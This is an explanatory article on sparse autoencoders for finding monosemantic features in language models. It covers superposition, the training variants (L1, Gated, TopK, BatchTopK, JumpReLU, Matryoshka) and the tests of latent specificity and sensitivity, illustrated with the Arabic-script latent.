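# Sparse autoencoders for finding monosemantic features, and the use of activation density and reconstruction error to rank them

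## What problem do sparse autoencoders address?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations (internal numerical values) of a larger one, usually a language model, to work out what those values represent. It learns to reconstruct them from a large set of features, using only a few for each piece of text. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning that a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Because there is no known set of correct features to compare against, researchers judge quality indirectly. The two oldest measures are activation density, which is how often each feature is active, and reconstruction error, which is how much the reconstructed values differ from the originals. The usefulness of either measure depends on what the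 autoencoder is supposed to find.

### Neurons with several meanings

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another.

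Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer for one token, whether in the stream or across the neurons.

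Interpreting a neural network would be slow but straightforward if each neuron represented one thing. Some neurons in image classifiers come close, such as those that detect curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single property that humans can understand.

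The residual stream is even harder to interpret. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

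### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong place to look, the natural next candidate is a direction: a particular pattern across many neurons or coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent properties of their input this way. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the hypothesis in general form. Each feature has its own direction d, and when several features are present with strengths f, the activation is the weighted sum

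x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, since a mixture of cat and car would qualify. The second, "any property humans understand", excludes things a network might discover before people do. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

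However it is defined, a feature belongs to the model. A latent is a hidden unit that the autoencoder learns, with an associated direction, and it may or may not match a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) both make this distinction. Others use the terms differently: Bricken's team called the learned units "features", and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature" for the unit and "concept" for the property. Calling the units features makes it easy to overlook the most important question, which is whether they match features of the model. Training an autoencoder produces latents even if there are no features for them to match.

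*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version already has counterexamples, since researchers found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version still stands, partly because it is so hard to refute. Tests of either version can also miss a linear representation by looking for the wrong features. Researchers looking for the board state inside a model trained on games of Othello first tried linear readouts for "black" and "white" pieces, which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Readouts for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

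### Why overlapping features can be separated

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because models represent many more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A layer with 512 neurons could in principle give each feature its own neuron if it represented 512 features or fewer, so representing features as directions does not by itself explain polysemanticity. When there are many more features than neurons, most neurons have to take part in several features at once.

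Representing more features than there are dimensions sometimes loses information. For example, three features in a plane can be represented by arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87). We can read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, then setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does.

| True strengths of A, B, C | Activation | Dot products | Reading after the ReLU |
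|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | (2.5, 0.87) | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, the strengths come out wrong, and the weaker feature can be read as zero. A better method could still recover both, because each point in the plane is a positive mixture of at most two of these arrows in only one way. When all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and no method can recover their strengths, because strengths of 1, 1, 1 and of 5, 5, 5 give the same activation as no features at all. Sparsity, the condition that few features are present at a time, makes the overlap tolerable.

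Unlike a plane, a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features fit if at most k are present at once and a plain dot product has to recover each feature's strength to within an error ε. If any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/k, the k features present disturb any one reading by less than ε in total. For m features this takes on the order of k² log m dimensions, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that linear readings cannot do much better, whereas unrestricted decoding methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product does not help much, which matters because both a neuron and an autoencoder's latent have roughly that form.

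The theorem shows that superposition is possible, and Elhage and colleagues showed experimentally that training can produce it. They trained very small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. For language models, the evidence for superposition remains mostly indirect. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron that best tracked Arabic script in their model responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This is suggestive because two languages seldom share a passage, so overlap between them rarely causes interference.

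### What an analyst wants from a monosemantic unit

An activation space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions is too large to inspect region by region, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues argue that the only way to understand it is to split it into units that a person can understand independently, and they set out what makes a split useful. A person should be able to describe when each unit fires, and the description should stay accurate on varied text. The unit's effect on later layers should also make sense and fit that description. Together, the units should account for a good share of what the layer does, or the descriptions will cover only a small part of the model.

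With such units, an analyst could monitor one that signals something worrying, adjust its activation and predict how the output will change, or trace an answer back to the properties of the input that produced it. None of this works well with the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Monitoring it would trigger alerts for four unrelated kinds of input, and suppressing it would interfere with how the model handles all four.

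### Why researchers take finished models apart

The cleanest solution would be to train models without superposition, for example by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on this approach before giving up. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at once, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

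To see how this can happen in a toy case, suppose there are four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. Each has a different correct next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or stays silent. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over inputs.

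If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever the neuron fires, for a loss of zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, it assigns equal probability to the three remaining tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow its prediction to two equally likely tokens, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every input.

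So the polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron. A neuron that fires on half the inputs carries one bit of information, while one that fires on a quarter of them carries about 0.81 bits. The extra information lowers the loss whether or not A and B have anything in common.

Bricken and colleagues base their claim about language models on their training runs as well as on the example with one neuron and four inputs, which would be weak evidence on its own. They concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally do better by representing more features ambiguously than by representing fewer features cleanly. An autoencoder instead learns to minimise the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction, and under squared error the advantage of the ambiguous unit can disappear or reverse. They therefore decided to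 leave the language model as it is and look for monosemantic units afterwards, in a second network.

Others have since had more success with the first route than that verdict suggests. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that used a special activation function, the Softmax Linear Unit, to raise the share of neurons with a single meaning without reducing performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, reports on models with sparse connections. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The parts of the network needed for simple coding tasks were roughly sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. But when the team checked neurons against the full range of training text, only some were strictly monosemantic.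 The models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Retraining also doesn't help someone who needs to understand a model already in use. To link their sparse models to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues had to train translators between the two, which they describe as a kind of sparse autoencoder.

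### From visual cortex to language models

The idea of describing a signal with a few items from a long list came from neuroscience. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts Horace Barlow's proposal that sensory neurons encode the world accurately while keeping as few of themselves active as possible. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this into an algorithm. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and looked for 192 basic patterns from which to rebuild them. The algorithm minimised the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt patch and a penalty for using many patterns. The patterns it found were small, oriented and edge-like, much like those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, the standard method of the time, had produced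 patterns most of which did not resemble any found in the cortex.

They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, a check that later work on language models repeated in many forms. The algorithm found the components, including ones that were not perpendicular. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on the case that matters for superposition, in which there are more patterns than input dimensions.

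Lee Sharkey and colleagues applied the approach to superposition in 2022, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made synthetic activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a set of 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They then trained a one-layer autoencoder on these activations, with a penalty on the total activity of its hidden units. It recovered the original directions, which slightly surprised them because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well but still miss the features. It did miss them when the penalty was too weak. Results on a small language model looked different enough from those on the toy data that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

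Two papers followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Both teams reported latents easier to interpret than neurons.

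Bricken's team tried several more powerful algorithms for the same problem. They chose the autoencoder because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might find structure that the model itself cannot use. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the next layer could plausibly use whatever the encoder finds.

By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of language alone. It distinguishes four things that a "good" autoencoder might do: recover the true structure, yield latents that people can describe, reveal computations the model really performs, or help with a practical task. Success at one does not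 imply success at another.

It is hard to tell whether a given autoencoder has worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide them, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. Instead, they read through latents by hand, checked how often each one fired, measured the reconstruction error, and ran tests on toy models where they knew the answer.

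## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations?

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activation vectors at one place in the network. They then train the autoencoder on those vectors. The language model's weights stay fixed, and in the standard method the autoencoder learns only from the vectors, not from the text that produced them or the model's predictions. The 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues remains the reference case, and most later designs change only one or two of its parts.

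### Collecting the activations

Bricken's team trained a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover them all. They could also train it for far longer than usual, which they hoped would give cleaner representations. Finally, having only one layer makes a latent's effect on the model's predictions almost linear and easy to calculate. They acknowledged that this property might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

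They ran the transformer on 40 million passages and recorded the outputs of its 512 MLP neurons for 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. Then they shuffled the vectors so that each batch (the examples used for one weight update) mixed many passages. With 8,192 vectors in a batch and a million updates, training used a little over 8 billion vectors and repeated none of them. They found that avoiding repeats mattered and that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper". Their dictionaries had between 1 and 256 latents per neuron, and they did most of their detailed analysis on a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

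Later teams usually rescale the vectors as well. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The team divides all the activations from one place in the model by a fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. Raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without this step each layer would need its own training settings.

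### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder has one hidden layer. Suppose an activation x has n numbers and there are m latents, with m usually much larger than n. The encoder turns x into m latent values f, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent, and c holds one bias per latent. D is the decoder matrix, and each of its columns is a decoder direction dᵢ. The reconstruction in the second equation is therefore a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the model's activations have the same form, with features in place of latents.

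Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the batch:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values (none of which is negative) multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Values of λ from different papers are not always comparable, because Bricken's team averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector and others sum it.

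After each batch, the training software computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Bricken's team used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

### One activation worked by hand

Suppose an activation is x = (2.5, 2.5) and the decoder bias is b = (1, 0.5). Subtracting the bias leaves (1.5, 2). The autoencoder has four latents, and for simplicity, each uses the same vector for its encoder row and its decoder direction.

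| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (1.5, 2) | Encoder bias | Value after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Two latents fire, so the decoder adds 0.5 × (0, 1) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the bias, which gives a reconstruction of (1.6, 1.8). This differs from the original by (0.9, 0.7), so the reconstruction error is 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.3. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.15 and the loss is 1.3 + 0.15 = 1.45.

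The same dictionary could achieve a much lower loss. Since (1.5, 2) is exactly 2.5 times the direction of latent 3, that latent alone at a value of 2.5 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, for a loss of 0.25. Latents 1 and 2 at values of 1.5 and 2 would also reconstruct it perfectly, but for a loss of 0.35. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the penalty, which is smaller for the single latent.

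The gradient with respect to latent 3's value is 0.1 − 2 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = −2.1, so the update raises that value. It also raises latent 2's value at first. Once latent 3 accounts for nearly all of the activation, the penalty on latent 2 outweighs the little it still contributes to the reconstruction, and training pushes its value back towards zero. Latents 1 and 4 are zero, so they get no gradient from this activation. A latent that is zero on every activation gets no gradient at all and is called dead.

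### Biases, unit length and separate weights

The autoencoder subtracts the decoder bias b from each activation before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Activations do not centre on zero, and without the bias some latents might have to fire on nearly every token to reproduce the average activation. When Bricken's team tested autoencoders on toy data with such an offset, those without the shared bias failed. The team initialised b to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The subtraction is only a convenience during training, and McDougall's team afterwards absorbs it into the encoder's biases, which leaves the output unchanged.

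Each decoder direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the L1 penalty without reducing the number of latents that fire. In the example, latent 3 contributes 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8). Halving the latent's value and doubling the length of its direction gives 1.25 × (1.2, 1.6), which is the same vector at half the penalty. Repeating this could bring the penalty close to zero.

The simplest way to enforce the constraint is to rescale every direction after each update. Bricken and colleagues found that this interferes with Adam, because its running statistics then include changes in length that the rescaling immediately undoes. They lowered the loss slightly by removing the part of the gradient that points along each direction before each update. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that the constraint is unnecessary if the penalty multiplies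 each latent's value by the length of its direction, because shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate then no longer reduces the penalty.

Many autoencoders use one set of weights for both encoding and decoding. Sparse autoencoders usually don't, because detecting a feature and reconstructing it need different vectors. In the example, latent 2's encoder row is (0, 1), so it gives 0.8 for every unit of latent 3's direction in the activation, even when latent 2's own direction is absent. A row of (−1.33, 1) would give 0 for latent 3's direction and still give 1 for latent 2's. The decoder direction can't be adjusted this way because it has to match the feature's direction to reconstruct it.

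Bricken's team found that encoder and decoder directions differed in their trained autoencoders. Three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. Recent training recipes start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, then let the two diverge during training.

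### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. They cannot minimise it with gradient descent, because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes how many latents fire, so the gradient is zero. They use the L1 penalty instead because it has a usable gradient, but it depends on how strongly each latent fires as well as whether it fires.

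Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction, and the correct value for some activation is a. The loss for a value f is

(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best value is f = a − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a = 1 and λ = 1, where the autoencoder outputs 0.5 even though it could reconstruct the input perfectly. The loss is 0 + 1 = 1 at the correct value and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 at the shrunken one.

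The L1 penalty reduces each activation by the same λ/2, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their value. With λ = 1, an activation of 10 becomes 9.5, an activation of 1 becomes 0.5, and anything under 0.5 becomes 0. Shrinking a latent that still fires does not increase sparsity.

Two experiments measured the effect in trained autoencoders. The Gated paper calculated the factor by which reconstructions would have to be scaled to best fit the activations. Ordinary autoencoders' reconstructions were too small, increasingly so at higher λ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) kept the same latents active and searched for the values that would minimise the reconstruction error. For autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the original ones.

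"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports an experiment that froze a trained autoencoder's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent to undo the shrinkage. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap in quality between that autoencoder and the gated design remained. The penalty had apparently also made the learned directions worse, which rescaling can't fix.

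### Gated autoencoders

In a ReLU encoder, a single number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. This causes a problem in the earlier example, where the four latents score 1.5, 2, 2.5 and −1.5 with the encoder biases set to zero, but only the third should fire.

| Rule | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 0 | (4, 4.5) | 6.25 |
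| ReLU, bias of −2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | (1.3, 0.9) | 4 |
| Fire only above 2.2, at full value | 0, 0, 2.5, 0 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 |

A bias low enough to zero the spurious latents also lowers the correct latent by 2. A threshold can zero the spurious latents without changing the correct one. Every successor to the 2023 design uses some form of threshold, and they differ mainly in how they set it.

The Gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent. The latent fires if the first number, the gate, is above zero, and the second number gives its value when it fires. Both use the same encoder row with different biases and scales, which adds only two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies to the gate's positive values, so it no longer pulls down the values used in the reconstruction.

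An on-off gate passes back no gradient, so training needs a third loss term. This term measures the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate's positive values through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the penalised values from distorting the decoder directions. Unfreezing it reduced performance.

The extra term raises the computation for each update by 50%. Training time typically increases much less, because much of it is spent producing the activations or loading them from disk. For a fair comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents. On models of up to seven billion parameters, the Gated autoencoders typically reached similar reconstruction quality with half as many latents firing, and the shrinkage disappeared. In a blind test, people rated the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable. The Gated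 latents were rated slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, an idea from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives dead latents. In the example, k = 1 would keep latent 3 at its full value of 2.5.

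With TopK, researchers choose L0 directly instead of training with several values of λ to find the L0 each one gives. TopK also removes shrinkage. When the team re-optimised the values of the active latents, those values no longer increased on average. On GPT-2 small, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0, and about as well as Gated ones. The team used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

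The main drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. Gao's team listed this as a limitation and said it would be ideal to constrain the average number per token instead. The autoencoder also overfits to the k used in training. If more latents are later allowed to fire, the error falls slightly at first and then rises substantially. Adding a second reconstruction term to the loss, with four times as many latents and an eighth of the weight, fixed this but made results at the original k slightly worse.

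Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, constrained the average number of active latents per token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent values in the whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. In their tests, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. The beginning-of-text token, whose activation carries little information, had very few.

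With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This dependence makes no sense once the autoencoder is in use, so after training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces the ranking. The threshold is the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. At equal L0, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 small and the larger Gemma 2 2B.

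### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives every latent a threshold of its own and learns it. If a latent's score is above its threshold θ, the latent fires at the full score, and otherwise its value is zero. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire)

This penalises L0 directly, which seems to bring back the problem that L1 was meant to avoid. In the example, latent 3's score is 2.5, so moving its threshold from 2.20 to 2.21 changes nothing, and the gradient for the threshold is zero.

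Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by looking at the average loss over all activations, which does change smoothly. Among billions of activations, a few will have scores between 2.20 and 2.21. If the threshold rises past them, each one saves λ and adds some reconstruction error. The gradient of the average loss with respect to one threshold is therefore

(I − λ) × p

where I is the average rise in squared error when the latent drops out right at its threshold, and p is how densely the scores are packed there. If the latent's weakest firings reduce the error by less than λ, the threshold goes up. If they reduce it by more, the threshold goes down.

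The software estimates this from a batch using only the scores that fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased. The team used a width of 0.001 on activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. In the training code, this estimate replaces the true derivative, which is zero. Such a replacement is called a straight-through estimator. It passes the penalty's gradient only to the thresholds, and all the other weights are trained only on the reconstruction error, so JumpReLU does not shrink activations.

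On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated ones at the same L0, and as accurately as TopK or slightly more so. They also take less compute to train than either, because they don't need the Gated design's second pass through the decoder or TopK's partial sort. However, researchers must choose the window width and the starting threshold. With the plain penalty they also cannot set L0 in advance, although penalising the squared distance from a target L0 brings it close to the target. Like TopK, JumpReLU produces more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than the Gated design does.

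Neither JumpReLU nor BatchTopK is clearly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They also measured how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. On this measure, BatchTopK did better at every setting tested on GPT-2 small, but only at the lowest setting, k = 16, on Gemma 2 2B.

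### Matryoshka autoencoders

All these designs aim for the best reconstruction from the fewest active latents, and that aim can produce bad latents. Suppose a model represents the name "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular features of strength 1, one for female words and one for Lily. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature reconstructs the name perfectly with two latents firing. If the Lily latent's direction instead combines both features, that latent can reconstruct the name perfectly on its own. Any pressure towards sparsity favours this second arrangement, in which the latent for female words fires on female words except Lily.

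Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a general latent, such as one for punctuation, breaks up completely into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Both problems get worse as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for more specialised latents.

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is the remedy proposed by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, for example after the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and the full set. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every cut-off, each time using only the latents before it:

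loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + …

Suppose the latent for female words comes before the first cut-off and the Lily latent comes after it. The first group now has to reconstruct the name "Lily" without the Lily latent. Its squared error is 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so training now penalises the general latent for not firing on "Lily". Latents that are useful on many inputs tend to end up early in the order, and specialised ones later.

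Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction term, so it needs a separate mechanism for sparsity. Bussmann's team used a ReLU on toy data and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. The toy data came from a tree of known features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. An ordinary autoencoder learned parent latents that failed to fire whenever a child was present, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features almost exactly. The same failure appeared in real text, with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired consistently on female words, including "Lily", but the corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 did not fire on that name.

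A Matryoshka autoencoder takes a little longer to train than an ordinary one. It also has a slightly higher reconstruction error, the oldest measure of quality, even where its latents are closer to the true features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

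### Designs in use in 2026

The autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on December 19, combine JumpReLU, a penalty on the squared difference between L0 and a target value, Matryoshka training, and an extra penalty on latents that fire too often. Their decoder directions still have length 1, as in 2023. The set covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents, and the target L0 values are between 10 and 150. McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained a selected few autoencoders further to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations.

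*Llama Scope* (2024), an earlier public set of sparse autoencoders, uses TopK on Llama 3.1 8B. It still fixes decoder directions at length 1 so that latent values cannot shrink while the directions grow to compensate, even though it has no L1 penalty that this rescaling would lower.

BatchTopK is a common choice in smaller research projects. It is the default in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long latents stay active across a text, uses it throughout, and so does *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence in proteins. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, which makes it the same kind of encoder as JumpReLU, except that all latents share one threshold instead of each having its own.

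The encoder still generally scores each latent with a dot product, as it did in 2023. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that this is a mistake for most modern transformers. A dot product grows with the length of the activation, but these models discard that length when they normalise each attention or MLP layer's input from the residual stream. In their experiment, swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping the lengths. Under TopK or BatchTopK, latents that respond mainly to length can crowd out ones that respond to content.

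An alternative encoder multiplies the cosine of the angle between the activation and the encoder row by the activation's length raised to a learned power a. This is the usual dot product when a = 1 and ignores length when a = 0. When the autoencoder was trained on activations from Qwen3-8B, a settled at about 0.26. Reconstruction error was practically the same as with a standard BatchTopK autoencoder, but the best single latent for each labelled concept identified it with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 67% for the standard version. The standard version was better at detecting sentiment, where the activation's length seems to carry useful information.

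## How is it tested whether a latent has a single meaning?

Training produces latents without labels. To find out what a latent means, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly, guess what those passages have in common, and test the guess. There are three main tests, and a latent can pass one and fail another.

Two tests concern when the latent fires. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines specificity as the probability that the property the latent is thought to represent is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires when the property is present. Elsewhere in machine learning these are called precision and recall. The third test is whether setting the latent to zero, or raising it, changes the model's output in the way the interpretation predicts.

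Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 1,300 in Arabic script, and a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic. Its specificity is 810/1,000, or 81%, and its sensitivity is 810/1,300, or 62%. A latent that fired on only one token, an Arabic one, would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity below 0.1%.

Testing whether a latent is monosemantic mostly means testing its specificity, which is whether it fires only on one concept, since a polysemantic unit fires on unrelated things. Using a latent to catch harmful requests also requires sensitivity, because a latent that fires only on harmful requests may still miss most of them.

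### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues ran all three tests on a few latents, which they chose because a simple program can detect the property in question. One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a program can estimate how much likelier a string s is in Arabic-script text than in text generally:

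score = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times its share of the text. Arabic's share of these tokens is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its value is above 5. The weak firings on other text might mean that the latent's direction is slightly off. They also affect the output less, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect grows with its value.

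The latent is less sensitive than it is specific. It often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where a different Arabic latent fires instead. When a character takes up two tokens, the latent fires only on the second, and another latent fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and the program's score was 0.74. False alarms and misses both lower this correlation, so it reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

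The correlation was 0.8 for a DNA latent, 0.55 for a Hebrew one and 0.38 for a base64 one, but some of the disagreement came from errors in the programs. The DNA latent fired on sequences with spaces, which the program missed. The base64 program also picked up hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent.

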